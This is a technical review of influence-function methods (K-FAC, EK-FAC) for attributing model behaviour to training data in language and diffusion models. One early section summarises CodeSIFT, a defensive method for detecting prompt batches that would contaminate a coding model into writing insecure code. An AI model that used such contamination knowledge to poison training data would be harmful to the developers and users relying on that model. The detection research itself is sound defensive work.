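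Compression adds another source of error. Rank-32 storage compresses only the query gradients. Programs that store training gradients on disk usually compress those as well, often by random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to make it shorter. The scores then depend on whether the program applies the curvature before or after the projection, which a later section covers. Two results are comparable only if they used the same projection size or if neither used projection.

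### One factor instead of two

Some applications need much less accuracy. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir et al., 2026) uses a reduced form of K-FAC to check whether a batch of prompts contains some that lead a coding model to write insecure code, rather than to rank training examples. Its method, CodeSIFT, samples responses to each prompt, computes their gradients, multiplies them by an approximate inverse curvature and measures the length of the result. This length is the size of the weight change that adding the response to the training data would cause. A statistical test then checks whether the average length is greater for the batch than for a set of harmless prompts.

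They fit the curvature on The Stack v2, a public collection of code, because developers of open-weight models rarely disclose their training data. They use only 100 samples. They also simplify K-FAC in three ways: they skip the eigenvalue correction, which avoids the second pass and the storage of eigenvectors; they keep only one factor for each weight matrix; and they compute that factor from whole gradients, each scaled to length 1, instead of from separate activations and pseudo-gradients.

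They keep only the smaller factor, whose dimension is the width of the transformer's hidden state. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, 16,384 outputs and gradient $g$, they replace the two-sided product $S^{-1} g A^{-1}$ with $g\bar A^{-1}$, where $\bar A$ is the damped average of $g^\top g / \|g\|_F^2$. The smaller factor takes a seventeenth of the memory of both factors together, and inverting it takes a sixty-fifth of the operations. For layers that map back to the hidden state, they keep the output factor instead.

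The simplification discards more information than the size of the output factor suggests. For a single token, $g = \delta a^\top$, and the scaled product reduces to $aa^\top/\|a\|^2$. The pseudo-gradient $\delta$ cancels, so the factor reflects only the direction of the layer's inputs. This factor resembles the matrix in Benzing's optimizer FOOF. With several tokens, some information about the gradients remains. The method also takes its labels from the text in the curvature sample instead of using the sampled labels that $G$ requires.

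Quinzan and colleagues argue that the accuracy of the approximation matters less here because they apply the same one to both harmful and harmless prompts. Errors common to both sets cancel out, so only errors that differ between them could bias the test. That is reasonable for a comparison of averages, but errors don't cancel this way in a ranking of individual training examples.

The researchers tested CodeSIFT on three coding models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using 400 malicious and 400 harmless prompts they wrote themselves. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a contaminated batch gets a more suspicious result than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. For prompts about authentication, AUROC was between about 0.6 and 0.85 at the lowest share of malicious prompts tested, and approached 1 when 40% to 50% of the batch was malicious. For prompts about infrastructure, it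 peaked between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the model. Clean batches triggered false alarms at about the rate set by the chosen significance level.

These results show that the score can separate the two kinds of batch, but not that the curvature is responsible, because the baselines were three programs that scan code for known weaknesses. Comparing the score with the plain gradient norm would show how much the remaining factor contributes.

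## Reused weights, and the restriction to MLP layers in large transformers

The K-FAC derivation assumed that a network applies each weight matrix once per example. But a language model applies the same matrix at every token of a sequence, and a convolution applies the same filter at every position of an image. With $T$ positions, the layer's pseudo-gradient is a sum of outer products, and its block contains a term for every pair of positions:

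$$g = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \otimes \delta_t, \qquad G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\sum_{t'} a_t a_{t'}^\top \otimes \delta_t \delta_{t'}^\top\Big].$$

Here $a_t$ is the layer's input at position $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the pseudo-gradient of the total loss with respect to the pre-activations there. A sequence of 512 tokens gives 262,144 terms, of which only 512 pair a position with itself and the rest are cross terms between different positions.

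Many cross terms vanish on average. A language model makes one prediction per token, and K-FAC samples a separate label for each, so pseudo-gradients from different predictions are independent with mean zero and their products average to zero. The remaining cross terms come from single predictions that depend on the matrix at several positions, because attention lets a prediction use what the network computed at earlier tokens. These terms generally persist in earlier layers but disappear in the last MLP of a transformer, where no attention follows and each prediction depends on the matrix only at its own position.

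### Three assumptions for convolutions

Grosse and Martens (2016), in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*, extended K-FAC to image networks. At each position, a convolution flattens a small patch of its input into a vector and multiplies it by the weight matrix. Their running example is the second convolution layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. This layer has 48 input channels, 5-by-5 patches and 128 output channels, so its weight matrix has 1,201 inputs (including one for the bias) and 128 outputs. The network applies this matrix at 27 × 27 = 729 positions. The layer's exact Fisher block would have 60.5 billion entries.

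To reduce this block to two factors, they make three assumptions:

1. The activations are independent of the pseudo-gradients, as in ordinary K-FAC. This separates every term into an activation part and a gradient part.
2. The statistics are the same across the image. The mean activation doesn't depend on position, and the correlation between two positions depends only on the displacement between them.
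3. Pseudo-gradients at different positions are uncorrelated. This removes all the cross terms.

The second assumption makes the gradient part identical in all 729 remaining terms, so it comes out of the sum:

$$G_\ell \approx \Big(\sum_t \mathbb{E}[a_t a_t^\top]\Big) \otimes \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\delta_t \delta_t^\top]\Big).$$

The two factors for the AlexNet layer have about 1.46 million entries together, some 41,000 times fewer than the exact block.

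Grosse and Martens consider the second assumption fairly harmless, since anyone who uses a convolution already treats all positions alike. But when they ignored the edges of the image, their covariance estimates were very inaccurate, especially in higher layers, where the filters are nearly as large as the image. So they compute the activation factor directly from the patches, with zeros beyond the edge. They report that the third assumption, though it looks more severe, described the networks they examined quite well. It may not hold for other networks, and a later section describes a convolutional network on which EK-FAC did poorly.

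### Expand and reduce

The third assumption can fail badly in a simple network. Suppose a network has no activation functions and averages its outputs over all positions before making a single prediction. Every position then affects the prediction in the same way, so the pseudo-gradients are identical across positions instead of uncorrelated. If the activations are identical too, dropping the cross terms understates the curvature by a factor of $T$, or 729 in an image of AlexNet's size.

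Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, therefore distinguish two settings by counting the terms in the loss. In the expand setting, each example has one loss term per position, as in language modelling. In the reduce setting, the network combines the positions before the loss, so each example has only one term, as in image classification. Each setting has a matching version of K-FAC:

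$$\text{Expand: } A = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_t a_t^\top\Big], \quad S = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \delta_t\delta_t^\top\Big].$$

$$\text{Reduce: } A = \mathbb{E}[\bar a \bar a^\top], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[\bar\delta\bar\delta^\top], \quad \bar a = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_t, \quad \bar\delta = \sum_t \delta_t.$$

K-FAC-expand treats every position as a separate example, and for convolutions it is the same approximation as in the 2016 paper. K-FAC-reduce first combines the positions within each example. One can use either version in either setting, but Eschenhagen and colleagues prove that each is exact in its own setting for deep linear networks with squared error. For K-FAC-reduce, this holds only if the network combines the positions through a sum or an average. The proofs don't carry over to transformers. The expand result fails even for very simple transformer models, because attention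 links the positions.

Language-model implementations, including the one in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use K-FAC-expand. K-FAC-reduce needs less computation. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and sequences of 512 tokens, computing its activation factor takes about 19 million multiplications per sequence, compared with 8.6 billion for K-FAC-expand. The saving in elapsed time is much smaller, presumably because both versions need the same forward and backward passes. On nanoGPT, a small implementation of GPT-2, K-FAC-reduce took 70% as long as K-FAC-expand. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* implements K-FAC-expand but not yet K-FAC-reduce.

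The two versions trained networks about equally well. On a vision transformer, K-FAC-expand reached the target accuracy in 72% as many steps as the reference optimizer, and K-FAC-reduce in 76%. Benzing's experiments showed, however, that training speed is little evidence of how accurate the curvature is. A more relevant test used the curvature matrix to choose the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, for an image classifier. K-FAC-reduce took half as long as K-FAC-expand, but its models had a worse test loss, 0.70 against 0.42 without data augmentation and 0.35 against 0.24 with it.

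### One prediction that depends on two positions

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and a single prediction depends on it at two positions. At the first position, $a_1 = (2, 0)$ and $\delta_1 = (2, 0)$. At the second, $a_2 = (0, 1)$ and $\delta_2 = (0, 1)$. The sampled label gives both pseudo-gradients the same random sign, so the summed gradient is

$$g = \pm\big(a_1 \otimes \delta_1 + a_2 \otimes \delta_2\big) = \pm(4, 0, 0, 1).$$

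The exact block, $gg^\top$, has curvature 17 along $g$ and zero in every perpendicular direction. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the gradient's self-influence is $17/17.1 \approx 0.994$.

K-FAC-expand averages $A$ over the two positions and sums $S$, which gives diagonal factors with entries $(2, 0.5)$ and $(4, 1)$. The Kronecker eigenbasis is therefore the coordinate axes.

| Method | Curvature along the four axes | Self-influence of $g$ |
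|---|---|---|
| Exact | 16, 0, 0, 1, plus a link of 4 between the first and last | 0.994 |
| EK-FAC | 16, 0, 0, 1 | 16/16.1 + 1/1.1 ≈ 1.90 |
| K-FAC | 8, 2, 2, 0.5 | 16/8.1 + 1/0.6 ≈ 3.64 |

EK-FAC gets the curvature along each axis right but leaves out the correlation between the gradient's components along the first and last axes. These components always occur together, so the data constrains only one direction, but EK-FAC counts two, which nearly doubles the score. K-FAC also gets the curvature along the axes wrong.

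No choice of factors would make EK-FAC exact here. Reshaped as a weight matrix, $g$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is 2, while every direction in a Kronecker eigenbasis has the form $w_j u_i^\top$, which has rank 1. In a layer that acts once per example, each pseudo-gradient has rank 1 and could in principle lie along one of these directions. When a network reuses a matrix, most gradients can't, because their rank is greater than 1.

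K-FAC-reduce does worse in this example. It combines the positions into $\bar a = (1, 0.5)$ and $\bar\delta = (2, 1)$, so all its curvature lies along $(2, 1, 1, 0.5)$. About a third of $g$'s squared length is perpendicular to that direction. K-FAC-reduce has no curvature there, so only the damping limits the self-influence, which rises to 56.2. Correcting the eigenvalues in K-FAC-reduce's own eigenbasis lowers it to 3.82, still twice the result for EK-FAC with the expand factors.

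K-FAC also depends on the scale of the factors. Eschenhagen and colleagues note that work on transformers usually leaves out the division by $T$ in $A$. In our example, this doubles K-FAC's curvature and lowers its self-influence to 1.90. Averaging both factors over positions instead raises the self-influence to 6.76. With 512 tokens, each of these choices would change the curvature by a factor of 512. EK-FAC gives 1.90 under all three conventions because it takes only the eigenvectors from the factors.

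### What the eigenvalue correction does for tokens

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* does not adopt the assumptions made for convolutions, because it is unclear whether they are justified for transformers and because the effect of reusing a matrix varies by direction. The curvature of the sum of $T$ tokens' contributions is $T$ times that of a single token if the contributions are independent, and $T^2$ times if they are identical. For 512 tokens, the two cases differ by a factor of 512.

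According to the paper, real directions probably fall between these extremes. Directions related to grammatical roles might be nearly independent from one token to the next, while those related to a document's topic would be correlated over long distances, so no single rescaling could correct both.

The paper solves this by fitting $A$ and $S$ as if all tokens were independent (the expand approximation), then measuring the eigenvalues on complete gradients, summed over the tokens of each sequence. The measured eigenvalues therefore reflect correlations between tokens along each basis direction. For transformers, the correction fixes errors from both the assumption that eigenvalues are products and the assumption that tokens are independent.

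EK-FAC fixes the second only along the basis directions. According to a footnote in the paper, it could miss significant off-diagonal terms if the correlations between tokens don't line up with the eigenbasis. The two-position example is such a case.

An implementation also has to sum the tokens' contributions before squaring. Suppose two tokens each contribute 3 along some direction. The square of the sum is 36, but the sum of the squares is 18. Code that squares each token's contribution separately would still correct K-FAC's product form, but it would again treat the tokens as independent.

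### Which matrices the 2023 study scored

The study covered four language models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The study included the MLP's two weight matrices and their biases from every block in its scores. It left out the attention matrices, the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors, and the normalisation layers that rescale the vectors between steps.

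Leaving out the non-MLP weights treats them as fixed, so the scores estimate how the model's response to the query would change if an extra training example were added and only the MLP weights could adjust.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* restricts its analysis to MLP layers for simplicity. It argues that this should be acceptable because MLPs contain most of a transformer's parameters and earlier research had located factual knowledge in them. It also notes that the restriction probably misses some influence that passes through the other parameters.

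Restricting attribution to MLP layers still leaves out a large share of the model. In a common design, the MLP's inner layer is four times as wide as the hidden state. With a hidden width of 4,096, the two MLP matrices have about 134 million weights per block and the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) have about 67 million, so a third of the weights in each block go unscored.

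K-FAC doesn't require the restriction to MLP layers. Eschenhagen and colleagues treat the attention matrices as ordinary linear layers that the network reuses across tokens, and Kronfluence can fit them because it supports any `nn.Linear` module. Scoring them as well would take more computation and memory.

To save more memory, the study divided the curvature within each layer of its largest models into further diagonal blocks. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, for example, splitting each factor into two equal blocks would halve the space needed for the eigenvectors and reduce total storage from 5.25 to about 3.1 times the size of the weights. The approximation ignores every correlation between units in different blocks. It is therefore coarser for the largest models than for the smaller ones, which may affect comparisons of influence across model sizes.

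### Missing influence and missing coupling

Leaving weights out can distort an influence score in two ways. The omitted weights may have influence of their own, which is then missing from the sum. They may also be coupled to the MLP weights through the curvature, which changes the correct inverse for the MLP weights. Evidence that one effect is small doesn't show that the other is small too.

Suppose there is one MLP weight and one omitted weight, each with curvature 1, and the query and the training example have the same gradient. The undamped scores are as follows.

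| Coupling | Gradient (MLP, omitted) | Exact | MLP weight only | Both weights, coupling dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | (1, 0) | 5.26 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | (1, 1) | 1.05 | 1 | 2 |

Without coupling, scoring only the MLP weight loses half the influence. In the second case, the omitted weight has no gradient, but the coupling still makes the score wrong by a factor of five. In the last case, the two weights have nearly the same effect, so scoring the MLP weight alone gives almost the right result. Adding the other weight's score without the coupling counts the same influence twice.

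K-FAC and EK-FAC ignore the coupling between weight matrices. Scoring the attention layers as well would therefore add their missing influence but still leave out the coupling, and could make the scores worse where the coupling is strong.

None of the 2023 study's reasons for its restriction concerns the coupling between the MLP weights and the omitted weights, and for some omitted weights this coupling can't be small in every direction. In many transformers, a normalisation layer multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned gain and passes the result straight to the MLP. Raising all the gains by 1% and lowering the MLP's first matrix by 1% leaves the output unchanged to first order. (If the layer also adds learned offsets, they have to rise by 1% too.) Along these two directions, the coupling is as large as the curvature of either set of weights. This resembles the last row of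 the table, so leaving out the gains may do little harm.

The same argument applies inside attention. Apart from any biases, the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product, so scaling one up and the other down by the same small percentage leaves the output unchanged to first order. Scoring both matrices while ignoring their coupling would count that shared direction twice.

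This argument doesn't cover coupling between the attention matrices and the MLP matrices. The evidence on that coupling is indirect because it comes from work that doesn't involve attention. It consists of Martens and Grosse's small digit classifier, whose inverse curvature matrix was close to block-diagonal, and the theory for networks with at most one hidden layer.

The evidence that the omitted layers have little influence is also weak. The number of parameters in a layer doesn't determine its influence, since a small layer can have large gradients or low curvature. The research on factual knowledge supports the restriction to MLP layers for queries such as who the first US president was. It is less relevant to other behaviours, such as copying text from earlier in a prompt, which depends on attention heads known as induction heads.

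*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found that, on average, influence was spread roughly evenly across the depth of the network. The study scored only MLP layers, so this finding doesn't show how much influence attention layers carry. It also found that layers near the input and output responded more to wording, while middle layers responded more to abstract themes, and concluded that scoring only some layers risks missing influential sequences. That conclusion is about depth, but different kinds of layer might also favour different sequences.

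*Steering by Influence* (2026) also scores only MLP matrices and cites the 2023 study for this choice. A direct test of the restriction would be to compute scores for a small language model with and without the attention matrices, then compare how well each set of scores predicts the results of retraining.

### Diffusion models

Work on image generators has gone beyond MLP layers. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) derives K-FAC for networks that combine linear, convolution and attention layers. Earlier researchers had avoided K-FAC for such models because they considered it too dependent on the architecture, but the expand and reduce framework removes most of that objection.

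A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training adds a random amount of noise to an image, and the network predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over noise levels and random draws. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

The first design choice is the curvature matrix. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the Gauss-Newton matrix obtained by linearising the network's output. For 32-by-32 colour images, the output has 3,072 numbers, so computing all its derivatives would take too long. Instead, they compute pseudo-gradients, replacing the true noise target with the network's noise prediction plus standard Gaussian noise. The outer product of the resulting gradient, averaged over many draws, gives the Gauss-Newton matrix up to a constant factor, which matters only relative to the damping.

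Earlier attribution methods for diffusion models instead used a form of the empirical Fisher that keeps the true noise as the target and averages each training image's gradient over noise levels and noise draws before taking the outer product. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that their choice is better motivated because it requires only that the network be close to linear. The empirical Fisher equals the Hessian only under a stricter condition, that the exponential of the negative loss is linear in the weights.

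For reused weights they choose K-FAC-expand, which suits a loss with a separate error for each pixel. They then correct the eigenvalues, which they say notably improves performance, and add damping. The version they recommend is therefore EK-FAC, although they call their method K-FAC influence.

Gradient storage also had to change for diffusion models. Storing each number with fewer bits worked much better than compressing query gradients to rank 32, as the 2023 language-model study did, probably because diffusion-model gradients aren't close to low rank. A short text query has few tokens, which keeps its gradient's rank low, whereas an image has many positions, and the diffusion loss averages over many noise draws.

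To test the scores, they retrained models on random halves of the training data and computed the LDS for images that the original model had generated. Their method outperformed TRAK in every setting. When it used the gradient of the training loss for the query, it also outperformed D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK with loss functions changed to raise the LDS on diffusion models. In a second test, on CIFAR-10 and a two-class version of it, they removed the 2% or 10% of training images with the highest scores and retrained. Removing the images chosen by their method raised the loss on the generated image more than removing those chosen by the other methods.

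TRAK uses the empirical Fisher and compresses gradients by random projection, while the new method uses sampled targets and Kronecker factors. The new method's better LDS therefore can't be credited to the Kronecker structure alone. The comparison also doesn't isolate the contribution of the attention layers.

The difference in sensitivity to damping may matter more in practice, because a method that works without tuning is easier to use on a model too large to retrain. TRAK and D-TRAK often failed completely when the damping was too small, and they lost accuracy when it wasn't tuned to the problem. K-FAC influence worked reasonably well with any sufficiently small value.

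Mlodozeniec and colleagues also report three results that are hard to reconcile with the theory:

- To predict changes in a lower bound on an image's log-probability, the gradient of the training loss worked better than the gradient of the bound itself. Similarly, the loss at a high noise level was sometimes a better guide to changes at a lower level than the lower level's own loss.
- The scores predicted that removing data would often reduce the loss on a generated image. In the retrained models, removal mostly increased it.
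- With enough training data, the probability of generating a given image hardly changed, whichever half of the data they removed.

The last result limits any attribution method, because there is little change to attribute. The first two suggest that the scores are better at identifying important training images than at predicting the size or sign of a change. Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend the scores for exploring a model and selecting data, but not yet for uses that need accurate numbers, such as copyright disputes.

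Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, used EK-FAC in a different kind of attribution method, which makes an image generator unlearn a generated image and then checks which training images it has forgotten. The unlearning step multiplies the generated image's gradient by an inverse Fisher matrix. The original version of the method kept only the diagonal of that matrix, and using EK-FAC instead improved the results. One query still took two hours for 100,000 training images because the method has to measure the new loss on every one, so they used the scores to train a much faster image-similarity search.

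## Accuracy against exact curvature and converged solvers

A direct test compares EK-FAC with a reference such as the exact curvature matrix, a converged solver's solution, or the measured effect of changing the training objective. These references take so much computation to obtain that nearly all the evidence comes from networks far smaller than the language models people apply EK-FAC to.

### Agreement with the PBRF

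*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* tests its influence estimates against the PBRF. The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and several regression datasets, and a 20-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For a given test example, they estimated how much each of 500 random training examples influenced the test loss, then computed the Pearson correlation between these estimates and the changes in loss under the PBRF. They computed the PBRF by running Adam on its objective until it converged. They averaged the correlations over ten random seeds and different test examples.

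When tested in the same way, EK-FAC and LiSSA matched the PBRF about equally well on every task, and both matched it better than the plain dot product of gradients did.

The methods ranked in the same order for a language model with 810 million parameters and five queries, one of which asked how inflation is measured. The target for this model was approximate, because the researchers ran many Adam steps to compute it but could not be confident of solving such a noisy problem accurately. The texts EK-FAC ranked highest shared words with the query, while those the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable relationship to it.

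EK-FAC's large advantage in running time depends partly on the number of queries, which was ten in this comparison. With one query, LiSSA's solves would take about a tenth of the time, while fitting EK-FAC would take just as long. With hundreds of queries, the gap would be wider.

Using the dot product amounts to assuming the same curvature in every direction, so its weaker performance shows that EK-FAC's curvature estimates contain useful information. We can't tell how much the eigenvalue correction contributes, because the comparison didn't include plain K-FAC.

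The agreement with LiSSA is harder to interpret, because in practice people stop LiSSA before it converges. The match means that EK-FAC's bias reduced accuracy about as much as LiSSA's remaining error did. EK-FAC still only approximates the iHVP, and ASTRA, a solver covered in the next section, improves on its scores. Two methods can also match the PBRF equally well without matching each other closely. If both have a correlation of 0.9 with the PBRF, their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.62.

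The correlations also provide little evidence about accuracy on the examples that matter most in practice. The study's searches looked for the top few sequences among millions, but a random sample of 500 has only a 5% chance of containing a sequence from the top 0.01%. The study also interprets its scores on an absolute scale, where a score of 1 means that adding the sequence would raise the completion's log-probability by 1. The validation doesn't test that interpretation, because a Pearson correlation stays the same if every score is too small by the same factor. The validation doesn't cover the largest models either, for which the study used a coarser curvature matrix.

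### From the exact Hessian to K-FAC in four steps

Hong and colleagues used networks small enough for the exact Hessian to fit in memory. They trained the networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and used another 179 images as queries. The networks had one, four or eight hidden layers of 16 to 128 units each, for a total of roughly 1,200 to 9,600 parameters. Hong and colleagues chose tanh units instead of ReLU so that the Hessian $H$ and the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ would differ even within a layer.

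To measure the LDS, they drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained 50 networks on each half with different random seeds. That makes 5,000 networks for each combination of depth, width and training time. Averaging over the 50 seeds removes most of the variation due to the seed.

They then moved from the Hessian to K-FAC in four steps:

1. Replace $H$ with $G$.
2. Drop the links between layers, which leaves one exact block of $G$ per layer.
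3. Replace each exact block with its EK-FAC approximation.
4. Replace EK-FAC's measured eigenvalues with K-FAC's products.

EK-FAC already uses the diagonal that minimizes Frobenius-norm error in its basis. The third step therefore measures the damage from the wrong directions, and the fourth the damage from the wrong eigenvalues.

Hong and colleagues didn't use damping, because it would have changed the differences between the methods and made the comparison unfair. Instead they used a pseudo-inverse with a threshold of $10^{-4}$ on the absolute eigenvalues. If $\hat H^{-1}$ is an approximate inverse and $v_1, \dots, v_N$ are training gradients, their error measure is

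$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\|H \hat H^{-1} v_i - v_i\|^2}{\|v_i\|^2}.$$

With a perfect inverse, multiplying by $H$ would return the original gradient and the error would be zero. The approximate inverses weren't compared directly with $H^{-1}$ because $H$ was singular or nearly so. Even the exact Hessian's pseudo-inverse can have a positive error, because it discards the part of each gradient that lies in the nearly flat directions.

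The first number in each cell below is the step's share of the total increase in error between the Hessian and K-FAC. The second is its share of the total loss in LDS. Both are rounded percentages.

| Hidden layers, units, epochs | $H$ to $G$ | Drop links between layers | Exact blocks to EK-FAC | EK-FAC to K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 16, 10 | 4 / 72 | 7 / 13 | 30 / −2 | 60 / 18 |
| 8, 16, 100 | 3 / 19 | 13 / 26 | 27 / 30 | 58 / 24 |
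| 8, 16, 1,000 | 0 / 5 | 8 / 47 | 51 / 9 | 41 / 39 |
| 4, 16, 100 | 0 / 40 | 9 / 25 | 39 / 12 | 52 / 24 |
| 1, 16, 100 | 0 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 29 / 34 | 65 / 46 |
| 1, 32, 100 | 1 / 12 | 20 / 47 | 9 / 10 | 70 / 31 |
| 1, 64, 100 | 4 / 19 | 22 / 25 | 39 / 21 | 35 / 35 |
| 1, 128, 100 | 9 / 14 | 20 / 43 | 26 / 10 | 45 / 32 |

### What the numbers support

Hong and colleagues conclude that better curvature consistently gives better influence scores, and their results mostly support this. Methods with a lower error generally had a higher LDS, and the order from best to worst was usually the Hessian, $G$, its exact blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. One exception is the negative share in the first row, where EK-FAC did slightly better than the exact blocks it approximates.

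Their abstract goes further and attributes most of both the error and the LDS loss to K-FAC's eigenvalues. The eigenvalues account for 35% to 70% of the error, and for more than half of it in five of the eight settings. But correcting them recovered only 18% to 46% of the LDS that K-FAC had lost relative to the exact Hessian, so the claim about LDS does not hold in any setting.

Several other statements in the paper need similar care:

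- It describes the switch from $H$ to $G$ at 10 epochs as a drop of about 71.6 percentage points in LDS. But the four LDS numbers add up to 100 in every setting, so 71.6% must be a share of the total loss. If K-FAC's LDS were 0.2 below the Hessian's, the switch would account for about 0.14.
- It mentions the network with 64 units as an exception, because there the third step added more error than the fourth. The same happened at 1,000 epochs, by a wider margin.
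- It concludes that the switch from $H$ to $G$ affects the scores mainly early in training. With eight layers, the share of the LDS loss does fall from 72% to 5%. With four layers, though, the switch still caused 40% of the loss after 100 epochs, more than any other step, while adding only 0.2% of the error.

Similarly, dropping the links between layers added 8% of the error at 1,000 epochs but caused 47% of the LDS loss. The methods' LDS scores were close by then, so the total loss was fairly small. The result still suggests that assuming independent layers can matter for attribution even when it adds little error.

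### Why the error and the LDS disagree

Part of the mismatch comes from the error measure. Suppose an approximation has the right eigenvectors but gives one direction the eigenvalue $\hat\sigma$ instead of $\sigma$. A gradient along that direction then has an error of

$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\hat\sigma} - 1\right)^2.$$

The error is 81 if the approximation understates the curvature tenfold but only 0.81 if it overstates it tenfold, and the error never exceeds 1 for any overstatement. In the earlier example with one confident and one uncertain group of inputs, the error is 11 for the weight whose curvature K-FAC understates and 0.69 for the one whose curvature it overstates. An average over many gradients can therefore depend mostly on a few directions in which K-FAC understates the curvature.

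The LDS, in contrast, depends only on the ordering. If K-FAC halved the curvature in every direction, the error would be 1, the same as for a vector of zeros, but the LDS would not change. A small error can lower the LDS more than a large one if it changes how examples compare.

Some of the variation between settings is probably noise. In networks with one hidden layer, the share of the LDS loss from dropping links is 9% with 16 units, 47% with 32, 25% with 64 and 43% with 128, and it's hard to think of a mechanism for this pattern. Hong and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty for short training runs and deep networks, and the shares have no error bars. The shares also depend on the order of the steps, so factoring the blocks before dropping the links might give a different split.

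### Depth, and the limits of the experiment

Hong and colleagues also measured each source of error separately and found that network depth had the clearest effect. The cross-layer terms made up a much larger part of $G$ in deeper networks. For each layer, they compared the leading 20% of the exact block's eigenvectors with those of the Kronecker approximation. The overlap declined with depth, and the eigenvalue correction can't fix this mismatch. EK-FAC's eigenvalues were closer to the exact ones than K-FAC's, increasingly so with depth.

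Longer training had milder and mostly favourable effects. The difference between $H$ and $G$ shrank, the links between layers became slightly weaker, and the Kronecker eigenbasis matched the exact blocks better.

Large language models have many more layers than these networks, which should make the dropped links more important. They also have far more output classes, which should make the links less important if the theory for shallow networks carries over. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger. Hong and colleagues say their results may not carry over to larger models, and that transformers and convolutional networks need their own tests because they reuse weights.

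The results may also depend on how Hong and colleagues inverted the matrices. They tried only one pseudo-inverse threshold and never tested damping on its own. A threshold can magnify a small error in an eigenvalue. Suppose the true eigenvalue is 0.00011, just above the threshold, and the approximation gives 0.00009, just below it. The pseudo-inverse multiplies the gradient by about 9,100 in the first case and by zero in the second. With damping of 0.001 and no threshold, the multipliers would be about 901 and 917. The damped scores that Kronfluence and similar programs compute may therefore be less sensitive to errors in the small eigenvalues than the scores in this experiment. Hong and colleagues suggest testing thresholds from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$ and damping values from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-1}$.

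### A case for the pseudo-inverse

The pseudo-inverse does have some theoretical support. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, a separate work from the diffusion study described earlier, arrive at it by following the effect of one example through a whole training run. Let $r$ be the rate at which the weights change as one reduces the weight of example $z_m$ in the loss. In a continuous-time version of gradient descent, it follows the equation

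$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -H r + \nabla L(z_m, \theta).$$

In directions where the curvature $\sigma$ is positive, the first term pulls $r$ back while the second pushes it away. The two balance at the influence function, where the component of $r$ equals the gradient's component divided by $\sigma$. In a flat direction nothing pulls $r$ back, so its component grows without limit if the gradient has a component there, and otherwise keeps whatever value it picked up earlier in training.

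Mlodozeniec and colleagues formalize this in a theorem about stochastic gradient descent. As training goes on, $r$ approaches the pseudo-inverse of $H$ times the example's gradient, plus a component in the flat directions that depends on the course of training. The theorem requires that the weights approach a local minimum with a suitably decreasing learning rate, that the example's gradient have no component in the flat directions, and that the non-zero eigenvalues stay bounded away from zero. The loss can be non-convex and have more than one minimum.

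One test of the prediction used a small regression task, estimating the strength of concrete. The correlation between influence functions and the result of differentiating through the training run rose to about 0.9 late in training, and smaller learning rates gave better agreement. The query gradients had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so omitting it made little difference to the predicted changes.

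This is good evidence that exactly flat directions do little harm in that task. It's weaker evidence for using a pseudo-inverse on a large model, whose training stops before it converges and which may have many eigenvalues close to zero without a clear gap. If $r$ starts at zero and $H$ stays constant, then after time $t$ a direction with curvature $\sigma$ has the weight

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\sigma t}}{\sigma}.$$

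For $\sigma = 0.01$ and $t = 10$, the weight is about 9.5. A pseudo-inverse gives 100 if its threshold is below 0.01 and zero if its threshold is above 0.01. Damping with $\lambda = 1/t = 0.1$ gives 9.1. So for a run that stops early, damping can be closer to the effect of training than the pseudo-inverse, even though the pseudo-inverse is correct in the limit.

### What retraining can measure

The same work offers another way to interpret comparisons with retraining. Because initial weights and batches are random, training on a dataset can produce a distribution of models, and removing an example changes that distribution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose distributional training data attribution, which predicts how the whole distribution changes.

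From this point of view, the LDS measures how well a method predicts changes in the average outcome, but not changes in the spread. In one of their examples, a small regression problem with a single input, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose images whose removal would reduce the variance of an output without changing its mean much, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

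They also dispute a common reading of the poor correlations with leave-one-out retraining, arguing that noise in the training runs can lower the correlations even when influence functions predict the average effect well. Suppose removing an example raises the average loss on a query by 0.001, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. Estimating the change with a standard error of half its size would require training 80,000 models with the example and 80,000 without it. A comparison based on a few runs would mostly reflect differences between seeds. Removing half the data at once, as Hong and colleagues did, produces a much larger effect, which 50 seeds per subset can measure much more reliably.

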